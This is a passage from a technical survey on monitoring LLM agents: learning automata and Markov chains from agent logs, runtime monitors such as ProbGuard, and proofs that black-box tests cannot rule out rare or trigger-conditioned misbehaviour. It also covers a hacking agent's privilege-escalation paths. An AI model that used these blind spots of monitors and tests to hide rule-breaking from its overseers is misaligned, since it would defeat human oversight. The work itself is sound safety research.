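Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, states the same limit for checks on shell commands and code edits. One check caught 95.8% of invalid commands before they ran and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. It tests whether a command is valid as written, without access to the model's intent, so it would pass a valid command that deletes the wrong folder. Agents that write their own commands also have no fixed list of tools to write contracts for, a problem discussed in a later section.

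A gate can make a careless agent look careful, because the company's database will contain no refunds to unverified customers. The refused calls show how often the agent tried to issue them. An overseer should keep a record of these calls, since the same agent may later run in a system without the gate. Such logs can also be used to learn models of the agent's behaviour, as researchers began to do in 2025.

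## Models of behaviour learned from language-model agents' logs (2025–2026)

Most of these models are finite-state machines, like those that LOCM learns, or Markov chains. A Markov chain adds a probability to each transition between states and assumes that this probability depends only on the current state. Each of LOCM's machines describes one object, such as an order, whereas these models describe the agent's entire run.

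These models also differ from action models in that they record what the agent tends to do next, rather than what it could do or what an action requires. An action model might include the rule that a refund requires a verified customer, and a capability model might describe what the agent can bring about when asked. A Markov chain learned from a log might show that 95% of refunds came right after a verification. The chain would be the same whether the payment tool rejects all other refunds, the agent insists on verification, or most customers proved their identity without being asked. It is therefore useful for noticing unusual behaviour, but not for ruling any behaviour out.

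### A machine from three logs

Suppose the careful refund agent has served three customers, all of whom had paid. The first log is verify, refund, close. The second is verify, close, refund, because the agent closed the case too early, before issuing the refund. The third customer dropped the request, so the log contains only close.

The simplest machine uses the agent's last step as its state. Counting what came next in the three logs gives a Markov chain:

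| Last step | Next step |
|---|---|
| none (start) | verify 2/3, close 1/3 |
| verify | refund 1/2, close 1/2 |
| refund | close 1/2, end 1/2 |
| close | refund 1/3, end 2/3 |

An overseer can see that, after verifying a customer, the agent issues the refund half the time and closes the case the other half. With thousands of logs instead of three, a shift in these proportions after an update would be worth investigating.

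The chain doesn't show whether the agent would refund an unverified customer. It contains a path from the start to "close" and then to "refund", with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%, but no log contains such a refund, and the careful agent would refuse it. The path exists only because the state "close" doesn't record whether a verification came earlier. A machine with a longer memory would lack this path, but that wouldn't prove such a refund impossible, because the careless agent could have produced the same three logs.

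### Learning from examples and from questions

Automata learning is the study of how to infer such machines. Its best-known algorithm is L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* works by querying whether the unknown machine accepts a particular sequence of steps and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the proposed machine is wrong, the answer includes a sequence that it gets wrong. With truthful answers, L\* finds the smallest correct machine after a manageable number of queries. The agent interrogation algorithm applies a similar idea to action models. A learner that has only a log cannot make either kind of query, and E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every finite-state machine from examples of accepted sequences alone. One reason is that a machine that accepts every sequence fits every log.

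Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, therefore aim for less. Their method recovers which steps followed which in the logs, not the process that generated them. It has four steps:

1. It replaces every message in a log with a symbol. A tool call becomes the tool's name, and other messages become labels such as "text from the user". The twelve public datasets they used have between 6 and 42 symbols.
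2. It arranges the runs in a tree, in which two runs share a branch for as long as their symbols are the same.
3. It merges all points in the tree that the same symbol leads to. The result has one state per symbol plus a starting state.
4. It deletes every transition that occurred only once in all the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The refund example used the first three steps. The fourth simplifies the machine, but it can delete the transitions an overseer most needs to see. For example, if the agent paid an unverified customer once in thousands of runs, the fourth step could remove that transition.

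Cho and colleagues measure how well a machine matches new logs by its replay fitness,

fitness = *k*/*T*,

where *T* is the number of steps in a run and *k* is the number that the machine can follow. They average this over all test runs. A machine that permits everything would score a perfect 1, so they also checked whether their machines reject altered runs. The machines rejected at least 99.9% of runs with shuffled steps. On τ²-bench, however, they rejected only 61% to 80% of runs from which a single step had been deleted. A skipped verification is a deleted step, so this is a serious weakness for an overseer.

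The table shows the results for τ²-bench and for SWE-agent, a system that fixes bugs in software. Its last column is explained below.

| Logs | Runs | Symbols | States | Fitness | Failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 2,000 | 24 | 25 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 800 | 17 | 18 | 1.000 | 0.86 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 1,824 | 18 | 19 | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 1,824 | 42 | 43 | 1.000 | 0.94 |

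The machines are small and take less than a second to build. Always guessing the most common transition predicts 69% of the next steps in the airline logs and 73% in the retail logs, compared with 31% and 27% for always guessing the most common symbol. Some of these predictions are trivial because a tool's reply always follows a call to that tool. In the SWE-agent logs, about half of the steps are messages to the agent rather than actions it chose.

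### Predicting failure from partial runs

Fitness barely predicts whether a run will succeed, because failing runs mostly use the same transitions as successful ones. Cho and colleagues instead trained a classifier on what happened in each state, such as how often the agent visited it, how long its messages were and how many errors occurred there. They added several measures of surprise, based on −log<sub>2</sub> of each transition's probability. In the refund chain, a refund right after a verification has a surprise of 1 bit, and a refund after closing the case has a surprise of about 1.6 bits.

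The last column of the table gives the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one; guessing would score 0.5. On ATBench, a dataset whose runs are labelled safe or unsafe, the classifier reached 0.89. The machine may account for only part of the classifier's performance, since for SWE-agent a simpler classifier scored 0.81 with the machine's features and 0.79 with statistics computed directly from the sequence of symbols.

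An overseer would rather know about a failure before it happens. The score was 0.66 with only the first tenth of each SWE-agent run, 0.73 with the first half and 0.77 with the whole run. These figures are somewhat optimistic for live use, because nobody knows during a run how much of it is left.

Cho and colleagues also simulated a simple rule-based live monitor that raises an alarm when the agent keeps returning to the same states or visits too few different ones. On SWE-agent, it raised the alarm on average 32% of the way through a run. It caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have had a higher F1 score (0.914) than the monitor did (0.904). A much stricter version that used only how often the agent looped raised no false alarms but caught just 11.3% of the failures.

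### One machine for four models

The τ²-bench logs come from four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A single machine built from all the logs had a fitness of 1.000 on each model's logs. Cho and colleagues conclude that, within these tasks, the shape of the behaviour depends more on the surrounding system than on the model.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the machine already included each model's transitions. In a better test, one model's logs were replayed on a machine built from another model's logs. Average fitness was still 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for the retailer and 0.990 for telecom. The models therefore almost always moved between the same steps, although with different frequencies.

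Showing that the tools and tasks cause this similarity would require changing the tools while keeping the model fixed. The closest test in the study replayed logs from one dataset on another dataset's machine. Fitness fell to between 0 and 0.51, but the datasets also use different symbols, so low scores would be expected anyway.

If Cho and colleagues are right, the machine partly describes the workplace. Any agent in the same customer-service job has to look up an order before changing it, and has to wait for the customer to reply. A company could therefore keep its monitor when it switches to another model. But an overseer might wrongly conclude from an unchanged machine that the new model is as careful as the old one.

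Failures depended more on the model. When Cho and colleagues trained the failure classifier on one model's runs and applied it to another's, the average score fell from 0.88 to 0.79, and the score for the airline fell from 0.93 to 0.77. A monitor therefore needs retesting when the model changes, even if the machine still fits.

### ATLAS: letting a language model choose the categories

Tool names make convenient symbols, but an agent that writes its own commands rarely repeats one exactly. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort such an agent's steps into categories. The language model first proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the computer's responses, then merges those that mean the same thing, and finally assigns a pair of categories to every step in each run. A pair might record that the agent checked its permissions and found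 one that it could exploit.

A learning algorithm called Alergia turns the sorted runs into a Markov chain. Like the method of Cho and colleagues, it starts with a tree of runs, but it doesn't automatically merge all points with the same label. It compares what happened next at both points and keeps them apart if the difference is too large to be chance. If a certain step followed *f*<sub>1</sub> out of *n*<sub>1</sub> times at one point and *f*<sub>2</sub> out of *n*<sub>2</sub> times at the other, the standard test keeps them apart when

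|*f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>2</sub>| > √(½ ln(2/*ε*)) · (1/√*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/√*n*<sub>2</sub>).

The parameter *ε* sets how much evidence the test requires. With enough data, Alergia could learn that closing a verified customer's case differs from closing an unverified customer's case, and so remove the false path from the refund example. Suppose a refund follows half of the closures with verification and none of those without. At *ε* = 0.005, the value Cho and colleagues used when they tested Alergia, the algorithm needs 48 closures of each kind to distinguish them.

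Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ATLAS on HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that looks for security holes. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and tried to gain administrator rights on 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines, with 20 runs per machine and up to 20 turns per run. The same model then sorted the agent's steps into categories.

The chains revealed some recurring strategies. On one machine, the agent could run any command as administrator without a password. It usually began by looking up the current user or checking its permissions, and after looking up the user it often wrote a malformed command. After finding the exploitable permission, the agent used it immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. On another machine, the decisive step was reading the command history.

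Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced the second of these chains from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success. For a third machine, they reduced 41 states to 7 by merging groups of states that the agent moved between in loops. The merging hid part of the solution, because one group contained the step of reading an important file.

ATLAS's accuracy is hard to judge. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report how often the language model chose the right category or how well the chains predict new runs. Twenty runs of 20 turns give at most 400 steps, about seven per state in the largest of these chains. Even if all 20 runs had reached the exploitable permission exactly once, a measured rate of 30% would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 54%.

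They measured whether the chains help weaker models. Two small models attempted each machine five times, with and without hints from the chains.

| Hints | Successes, 8-billion-parameter model | Successes, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Most common path to success | 1 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Short summary by a stronger model | 5 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Detailed guide by a stronger model | 5 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
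| One suggestion at a time, following the chain | 17 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

The chains evidently contain useful information about the task. But a chain that shows a way to succeed can help another model even if it misrepresents the original agent's habits, so the experiment is weak evidence of how accurately the chain describes that agent.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also plan to study whether the chains help people understand agents. There is some encouraging evidence from simpler agents, which moved around small grids and played simple games and were not language models. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, learned decision trees from these agents' observed states and actions, and had a language model explain the relevant branch in plain words. People who read the explanations predicted the agents' next actions more accurately.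 The conditions in a decision tree resemble preconditions, but they describe when an agent chooses an action, not when the action is possible.

### How errors in the grouping reach the result

Alergia can't correct mistakes in the categories it is given. Suppose the language model puts "look up the customer's account" and "verify the customer's identity" into one category, "check customer". The careless agent, which only looks up the account, then appears to check every customer before paying. The opposite mistake, splitting one kind of step into two categories, leaves fewer examples of each and makes the probabilities less reliable.

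Inconsistent labels are a subtler problem, because they look like inconsistent behaviour. Let *r* be the share of refunds that the agent really issues without verification. Let *m* be the share of real verifications that the language model labels as something else, and *f* the share of unverified refunds in which it mistakes another step for a verification. The chain will then show unverified refunds at a rate of

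*r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*m*.

If the agent skips verification in 1% of refunds and the language model mislabels 2% of the real verifications, the chain shows verification skipped in about 3% of refunds, and two thirds of these apparent violations are labelling errors. An overseer could find the errors by reading the original logs of the suspicious cases. If *f* is high, however, real violations look like ordinary refunds, and the overseer has no reason to check them. Checking a random sample of labels against the original logs would give an estimate of both error rates, although *f* is hard to measure when violations are rare.

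If a tool has a clear name, the safest solution is to use no language model and keep "verify" as its own symbol.

### Testing the chain: TraceToChain

A Markov chain can also estimate how likely an agent is to succeed within a given number of steps. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, give the example of a company whose refund agent succeeds in 72% of benchmark tasks, and which wants to know what a larger step limit would do. Their method, TraceToChain, describes each step by features such as the type of tool or an error code. It groups similar steps with a standard clustering algorithm, then fits a chain in which every run ends in success or failure. The probability of success within *d* steps is

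*R*(*d*) = *e*(*I* − *Q*<sup>*d*</sup>)(*I* − *Q*)<sup>−1</sup>*r*.

The matrix *Q* contains the probabilities of moving between intermediate states, *r* contains the probabilities of going directly from each state to success, *e* indicates the starting state, and *I* is the identity matrix.

The most useful feature of TraceToChain for an overseer is that it can reject its own chain. One test compares how long successful runs took with how long the chain predicts. Another checks whether the next step depends on the previous state as well as the current one. That dependence caused the problem in the refund example, where a refund after closing the case depends on whether the agent had verified the customer before closing it. Given enough logs, the second test could detect this, but it could still miss it if the agent performed several other steps between verifying the customer and closing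 the case.

In simulations, the two tests together accepted all 30 sets of runs from a genuine Markov chain and rejected all 15 sets that needed the longer memory. The timing test alone would have accepted all 15. On seven further sets of simulated runs, the predicted success rates were within about five percentage points of the observed ones. All these runs came from artificial chains, so the results don't show how often a real agent's logs would pass. Tran-Truong and Le leave real τ-bench logs to future work.

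### Intervening before a violation: AgentGuard and ProbGuard

AgentGuard, which Roham Koohestani presented in 2025, uses a probabilistic model to check an agent as it runs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say that people must define the model's states by hand. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating agents, describes AgentGuard as a way to monitor and contain problems within a single agent's run. According to the review, most work on monitoring offers such local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulations and evidence for an audit.

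*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also relies on human experts, who write the predicates that matter for safety. It uses the truth values of these predicates as the states of a Markov chain. In one example, the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the household robot is in the kitchen, and whether too much time has passed. During a run, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard can either stop the robot or add a warning to the language model's prompt.

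For the refund agent, an expert would include "verified" as a predicate. "Closed and verified" and "closed but not verified" would then be different states, so the false path from the earlier example would disappear without Alergia having to learn the difference.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, learning each chain from 30 runs.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
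|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the robot at the strictest threshold prevents most violations but also most of the work. Warnings balance safety and work better, although one run in seven is still unsafe. In separate tests on a driving system without a language model, ProbGuard raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3 but flagged 75% of safe scenarios at 0.5.

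ProbGuard depends heavily on its predicates. Cho and colleagues applied their version of it to ordinary agent logs without expert predicates, using the last step as the state instead. Its average AUROC for predicting failure was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for their own method. This comparison removed ProbGuard's main strength, but most companies that have only logs would also lack expert predicates.

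The estimated probabilities also have a mathematical guarantee, but it would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs per household task, and Wang and colleagues used 30. The guarantee assumes that the predicates capture everything relevant about the past, so it does not cover errors that arise when they don't.

When a transition is possible but absent from the logs, ProbGuard doesn't set its probability to zero. It estimates the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* as

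(*n*<sub>*ij*</sub> + 1)/(*n*<sub>*i*</sub> + *k*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *n*<sub>*ij*</sub> is how often this transition occurred, *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is how often the agent left state *i*, and *k*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of transitions that the experts consider possible. Suppose 30 customers have paid, and all of them prove their identity before anything else happens. If the agent could also have refunded them or closed the case at that point, the estimated probability of an unverified refund is 1/33, or 3%. After 300 such customers it is 0.3%. Both figures come from the formula and the number of customers, and they are the same for the careful agent and the careless one.

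## What can be recovered from behaviour in principle (2025–2026)

No method can distinguish the careful refund agent from the careless one using logs that both could have produced. Theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 address the broader question of what any method could recover from behaviour, however many tests it ran. One of their results is encouraging, and several are discouraging.

### The world model behind an agent's choices

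Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which reliably achieves complicated enough goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an outsider can reconstruct this model from the agent's choices alone. The model consists of the transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. This is a probabilistic action model, written out state by state.

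The theorem applies to agents that accept goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or several such sequences joined by "or". A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state eventually or in the next step. The goal's depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. The agent must see the full state and always choose the same way in the same situation. The environment must have finitely many states and constant transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other.

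The procedure offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the refund tool works in 70% of calls, and an overseer wants to recover this figure from the agent. The overseer sets a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. It can begin with action A and then make ten refund calls of which at most *k* succeed, or begin with action B and then make ten calls of which more than *k* succeed. The opening action doesn't affect the calls, but it shows which bet the agent took.

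| *k* | Chance that at most *k* succeed | Chance that more than *k* succeed | Better opening action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

A perfect agent switches from B to A at *k* = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. The overseer needs only the agent's first action each time, so nobody has to make the ten calls. A less reliable agent may switch at the wrong point. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could still choose B at *k* = 7, because 38% is more than 0.6 × 62% = 37.2%. The estimate would then be 8/10.

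In general, the error of the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

Each call adds two sub-goals and the opening action adds one, so a bet on 100 calls has depth 201. For the refund tool, the estimate from such bets is accurate to within 4.6 percentage points if the agent is perfect, and to within 6.5 if its failure rate is 50%. So even an agent that often fails at long goals reveals a lot about its environment.

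The bound is much less useful for rare events. If a refund call goes to the wrong account once in 1,000 times, the possible error with 100 calls is three times the probability, and the recovered model may leave the fault out. Reducing the error to a tenth of the probability would take a perfect agent and goals with about 200,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn such transitions. They also prove that an agent that optimises only for the next state reveals nothing about the probabilities, because it only needs to identify the best action.

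### Testing the recovery procedure

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, each with at most 5 possible outcomes per state. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Agent's experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
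|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Using goals deeper than 100 hardly helped, presumably because most of the remaining error came from the agent itself. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the procedure still worked well for the more experienced agents.

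However, these agents planned with an explicit model of the environment. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can use the agents' choices alone to extract a model that is known to exist. It is weaker evidence about agents trained without an explicit model, which are the more interesting case for an overseer.

### Randomness and hidden states

Language-model agents don't always make the same choice, and they rarely see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For the theorem to apply to an agent that chooses at random, the agent's failure rate must be below 1/2, because tossing a coin between the two bets already achieves at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing. In practice, the overseer has to repeat each query to find out which bet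 the agent chooses more often.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A bet on ten calls joins all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure with "or". For agents that don't choose at random, offering two sequences is enough, such as three successes in a row or five failures in a row. The error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

The extension to hidden states works only if the goals refer to the true state of the world. If they refer to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the probabilities. In the extreme case, all states look the same to the agent, and nothing about them can be learned from its choices. For the refund agent, "the customer owns the account" is a goal about the true state, while "the database lists the customer as verified" is a goal about what the agent observes, and usually the only one of the two that a company can check.

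### Knowledge of the world, not aims or limits

Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a model, while Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers the model from behaviour and a goal. The overseer has to supply the goals, so the procedure does not show what the agent would pursue by itself.

The procedure also does not map the limits of the agent's ability, because the theorem assumes the agent's success rate instead of measuring it. The careful refund agent has a failure rate of 1 on any goal that calls for a refund to an unverified customer, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those goals. The procedure is least reliable where an agent follows a rule of its own instead of pursuing whatever it is asked to.

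If the procedure works, the overseer might learn that the payment tool accepts unverified customers. That would be a fact about the tool, like one a tool contract might state. The theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes this knowledge, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Because the refund agent can't undo a payment, the procedure would also need a test environment in which the agent can reset the case.

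### The same record, opposite choices

Knowing how an agent behaves in one environment may not be enough to predict its behaviour in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It can predict exactly how each treatment affects its current patients, including their blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

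Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit every observation. The table shows the chance of a good outcome, calculated from their equations.

| | Current patients, either model | New patients, model 1 | New patients, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI that uses model 1 will give the new patients treatment 1, and one that uses model 2 will give them treatment 0. More data on current patients won't help predict which treatment an AI will give, because the models differ only in what they imply about an intervention nobody has tried. Planning researchers had the same problem when learning from logs, and they solved it by using queries.

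The observations can still rule out some choices. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact test for when they do, assuming that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the old environment and chooses what it expects to work best. Roughly, an overseer can rule out more choices if the new condition was common in the old data. For example, if the AI has often treated patients with this blood pressure, its behaviour with the new patients is easier to predict.

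### Certifying an average

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when a finite number of tests supports a claim about a whole family of tasks, such as all refund requests. The answer depends on whether the claim is about an average or about every case.

Averages are comparatively easy to recover from behaviour. By a standard bound, about 18,400 random requests are enough to estimate an agent's failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This holds for any agent because the bound relies only on random sampling.

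It becomes more expensive if the overseer wants a separate failure rate for each of *m* groups of customers. If the groups have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow in proportion to *m*/*ε*², where *ε* is the permitted error, so nothing beats testing each group separately. If the groups overlap, Wu and colleagues need only on the order of

(1 + *V*) · ln(*m*/*η*) / *ε*² tests,

where *η* is the acceptable chance that some estimate is too far off. They draw all the tests from one mixture *q* of the groups' requests. To estimate the failure rate of group *i*, they weight each result by *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*)/*q*(*z*), which is how much more common request *z* is in that group than in the mixture. *V* measures how badly the best mixture fits the group it fits worst:

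*V* = min<sub>*q*</sub> max<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*z*</sub> (*p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*) − *q*(*z*))² / *q*(*z*).

Suppose a company has 100 branches. Nine tenths of each branch's requests come from a mix that all branches share, and the other tenth is of a kind that only that branch receives. Then 1 + *V* is about 3.6, whereas it would be 100 if the branches had no requests in common. Testing all the branches together would save most of the effort of testing them separately.

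### Why tests cannot certify a rule

"The agent never refunds an unverified customer" is a claim about every case. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box tests can't certify such claims in general, even for simple systems. Suppose *n* yes-or-no facts describe a case, so that there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, and an evaluator wants to estimate the number of failing cases to within *M*. The evaluator can't do this reliably with *T* tests if

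*T* · (2*M* + 1) ≤ 2<sup>*n*</sup>/4.

The proof compares two agents:

1. The first agent never breaks the rule. The second breaks it in a block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive cases on a numbered list and nowhere else. The position of the block is random.
2. Imagine the evaluator testing the first agent and note which cases it picks. The chance that any of them lies in the second agent's block is at most *T* · (2*M* + 1)/2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at most 1/4.
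3. At least three times in four, therefore, both agents pass every test. Choosing each test in the light of earlier results doesn't help, because until the evaluator sees a failure, it picks the same tests for both.
4. The true numbers of failures are 0 and 2*M* + 1, so any single answer is off by more than *M* for at least one of the agents.
5. If a coin toss decides which agent the evaluator gets, it is wrong at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the time.

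With 30 true-or-false facts, there are about a billion possible cases. Even 268,000 tests can't reliably distinguish a perfect agent from one that fails in a block of 1,001 consecutive cases. Restricting the evaluator to simple agents wouldn't help, since the failing agent needs only two comparisons to check whether a case is in the block. One example would be a refund agent that skips verification for amounts between €417 and €418.

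Wu and colleagues prove the theorem for Boolean circuits, networks of simple logical operations, and expect similar results for neural networks. The theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't show that real agents hide their failures in narrow blocks.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

A less demanding aim is to see a rare failure at least once. If it occurs in a share *p* of cases, *m* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. To see it with 95% probability, the overseer needs about

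*m* = ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p* tests.

Srivastava (2026), who is not the Srivastava of the planning papers, calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that a tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of detecting a failure that occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. A thousand tests would miss it 37% of the time. If the failure occurs once in a million cases, a 95% chance of detecting it requires about three million tests.

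An agent that serves 10,000 customers a day would make the 1-in-1,000 mistake about ten times a day, and 3,000 tests cover less than a third of a day's work. Seeing the mistake once doesn't show how common it is, and estimating its frequency to within 50% of its true value takes about 15,000 tests.

By the same formula, if 3,000 random tests show no failure, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only for cases like those in the tests.

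### When the tests differ from real use

Srivastava calls black-box safety evaluation underdetermined when a condition that triggers bad behaviour is rare in tests but common in real use. One of his examples is a self-driving car that was hardly ever tested in snow but is owned by someone in a snowy region.

Let *e* be the share of test cases that contain the trigger, *d* its share in real use, and *L* the extra harm it causes on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava compares a safe agent with one that differs from it only when the trigger is present. Whatever method the evaluator uses to estimate the average harm in real use from *m* random tests, the expected error for at least one of the two agents is at least

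(*d* · *L*/4) · (1 − *e*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

Suppose the refund agent skips verification whenever a customer writes in Danish. Only one test customer in 10,000 does, but after the company expands to Denmark, one real customer in five does. If *L* is 1, any estimate made after 1,000 tests is still off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average for one of the agents. The tests will most likely show no failures, even though the agent skips verification in a fifth of real cases.

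Choosing tests cleverly doesn't help if the trigger cases follow no pattern the evaluator could discover. Srivastava also describes triggers that work like cryptographic keys and that no feasible number of tests would find. Like Wu and colleagues, he constructs the worst case and doesn't claim that trained models typically behave this way. He concludes that evaluators also need other safeguards, such as inspecting a model's internals and monitoring it in use.

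Changing the tests can be enough for an ordinary trigger such as Danish. After the expansion, one in five real requests contains the trigger, so if the overseer tests the agent on 14 of them chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one contains it.

### Why the planning proofs escape

The agent interrogation algorithm (AIA) recovers an agent's complete model from a modest number of queries. Its convergence proofs are consistent with the limits above because they assume that the agent belongs to a known family of models in which hidden blocks of failures can't exist. In a STRIPS-like model, if refunds don't require "verified", the agent will refund every unverified customer who has paid and not yet received a refund. With 30 propositions, those conditions hold in an eighth of all states, and a single query in any of them reveals the missing requirement. An agent that skips verification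 only for refunds between €417 and €418 has no STRIPS-like model unless the vocabulary includes a predicate for that range.

A STRIPS-like agent can still have abilities that it can rarely use. An action with 30 preconditions works in only about one in a billion states, so random tests would almost certainly miss it. AIA avoids this by assuming that a sample state in which the action works is available, then changing one proposition at a time. Thirty such queries are enough to identify the correct list of preconditions among the roughly one billion compatible with the sample state.

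The number of candidates therefore matters less than how they differ. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with parity functions, which determine whether an odd number of selected facts are true. With 30 facts there are again about a billion such functions, but any two of them disagree in exactly half of all cases. Twenty random tests will expose a given wrong function with a probability above 99.999%.

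Assuming that an action always has the same outcome reduces the number of queries even further. With four propositions and three actions, Richens and colleagues' procedure would have to estimate up to 768 transition probabilities, each requiring about seven choices if the bets are on 100 calls. AIA would need a few dozen queries in total, because one answer settles a line of the model permanently. Planning methods that allow for uncertain outcomes, such as QACE and PCML, lose this advantage, and they need more trials to detect a behaviour the rarer it is.

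The planning proofs therefore hold only if the assumption about the model family is correct. If the agent that skips verification between €417 and €418 is tested only with refunds of €50, all its answers fit a model in which refunds require "verified", and AIA will return that model without warning. To check the assumption, an overseer can compare the learned model's predictions with the agent's behaviour on a random sample of real requests. If 3,000 predictions in a row are correct, the model is probably wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases. Tests can support this claim about the average, but they don't certify the rule. For that, the overseer still needs a gate on the payment tool, because the gate is only a few lines of code and the overseer can prove what it blocks without testing the agent.

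## Where the assumptions fail for language-model agents

Besides a suitable family of models, AIA and its successors rely on assumptions about the environment and what the overseer knows. In their 2022 work on discovering capabilities, Verma and colleagues assumed a deterministic and fully visible world because the problem was unsolved even there. QACE later allowed chance outcomes, but it still required a fully visible state, a static environment, and an overseer who has the names of the capabilities and a test for every predicate. Several of these conditions nearly hold for the refund agent, but they rarely hold for an agent with a web browser or a shell, which is a program that executes any command the agent types.

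### A vocabulary with reliable tests

A learned model can only be as good as the tests that determine whether its predicates hold. Even in robotics these tests can be wrong. Verma and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts block *a* as on block *b* if both have the same horizontal position and *a* is higher. Under this rule, the top block in a stack of three would count as being on the bottom one.

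A database lookup can test whether "refunded" is true. But a policy may also require the customer's explicit confirmation, which no database field records, so a person or another language model has to interpret the conversation to check for it.

A missing predicate is a bigger problem than an inaccurate one. If no predicate represents an order's age, for example, a recent order and an old one have the same description but get different answers.

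*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses such contradictions to build a vocabulary of predicates. The robot starts with a few skills, such as stacking, and no predicates. When the learned model predicts that a skill will work in two situations but it works in only one, a language model that can read images compares the two and proposes a predicate that might tell them apart. It also does this when a successful attempt and a failed one appear to have changed the same things. SkillWrapper keeps a proposed predicate only if it improves the learned model's account of all recorded attempts, not just that pair.

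The table shows how well a planner did in a simulated kitchen with models based on different vocabularies.

| Source of the predicates | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, who also wrote the action model | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| The simulator's built-in predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| Language model, without contrasting pairs | 23% | 2% | 63% |

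The simulator's predicates describe every state exactly, yet the resulting models recognised fewer than half of the impossible problems, so an exact vocabulary is not always useful. SkillWrapper did less well with a real robot arm, recognising two thirds of the impossible problems.

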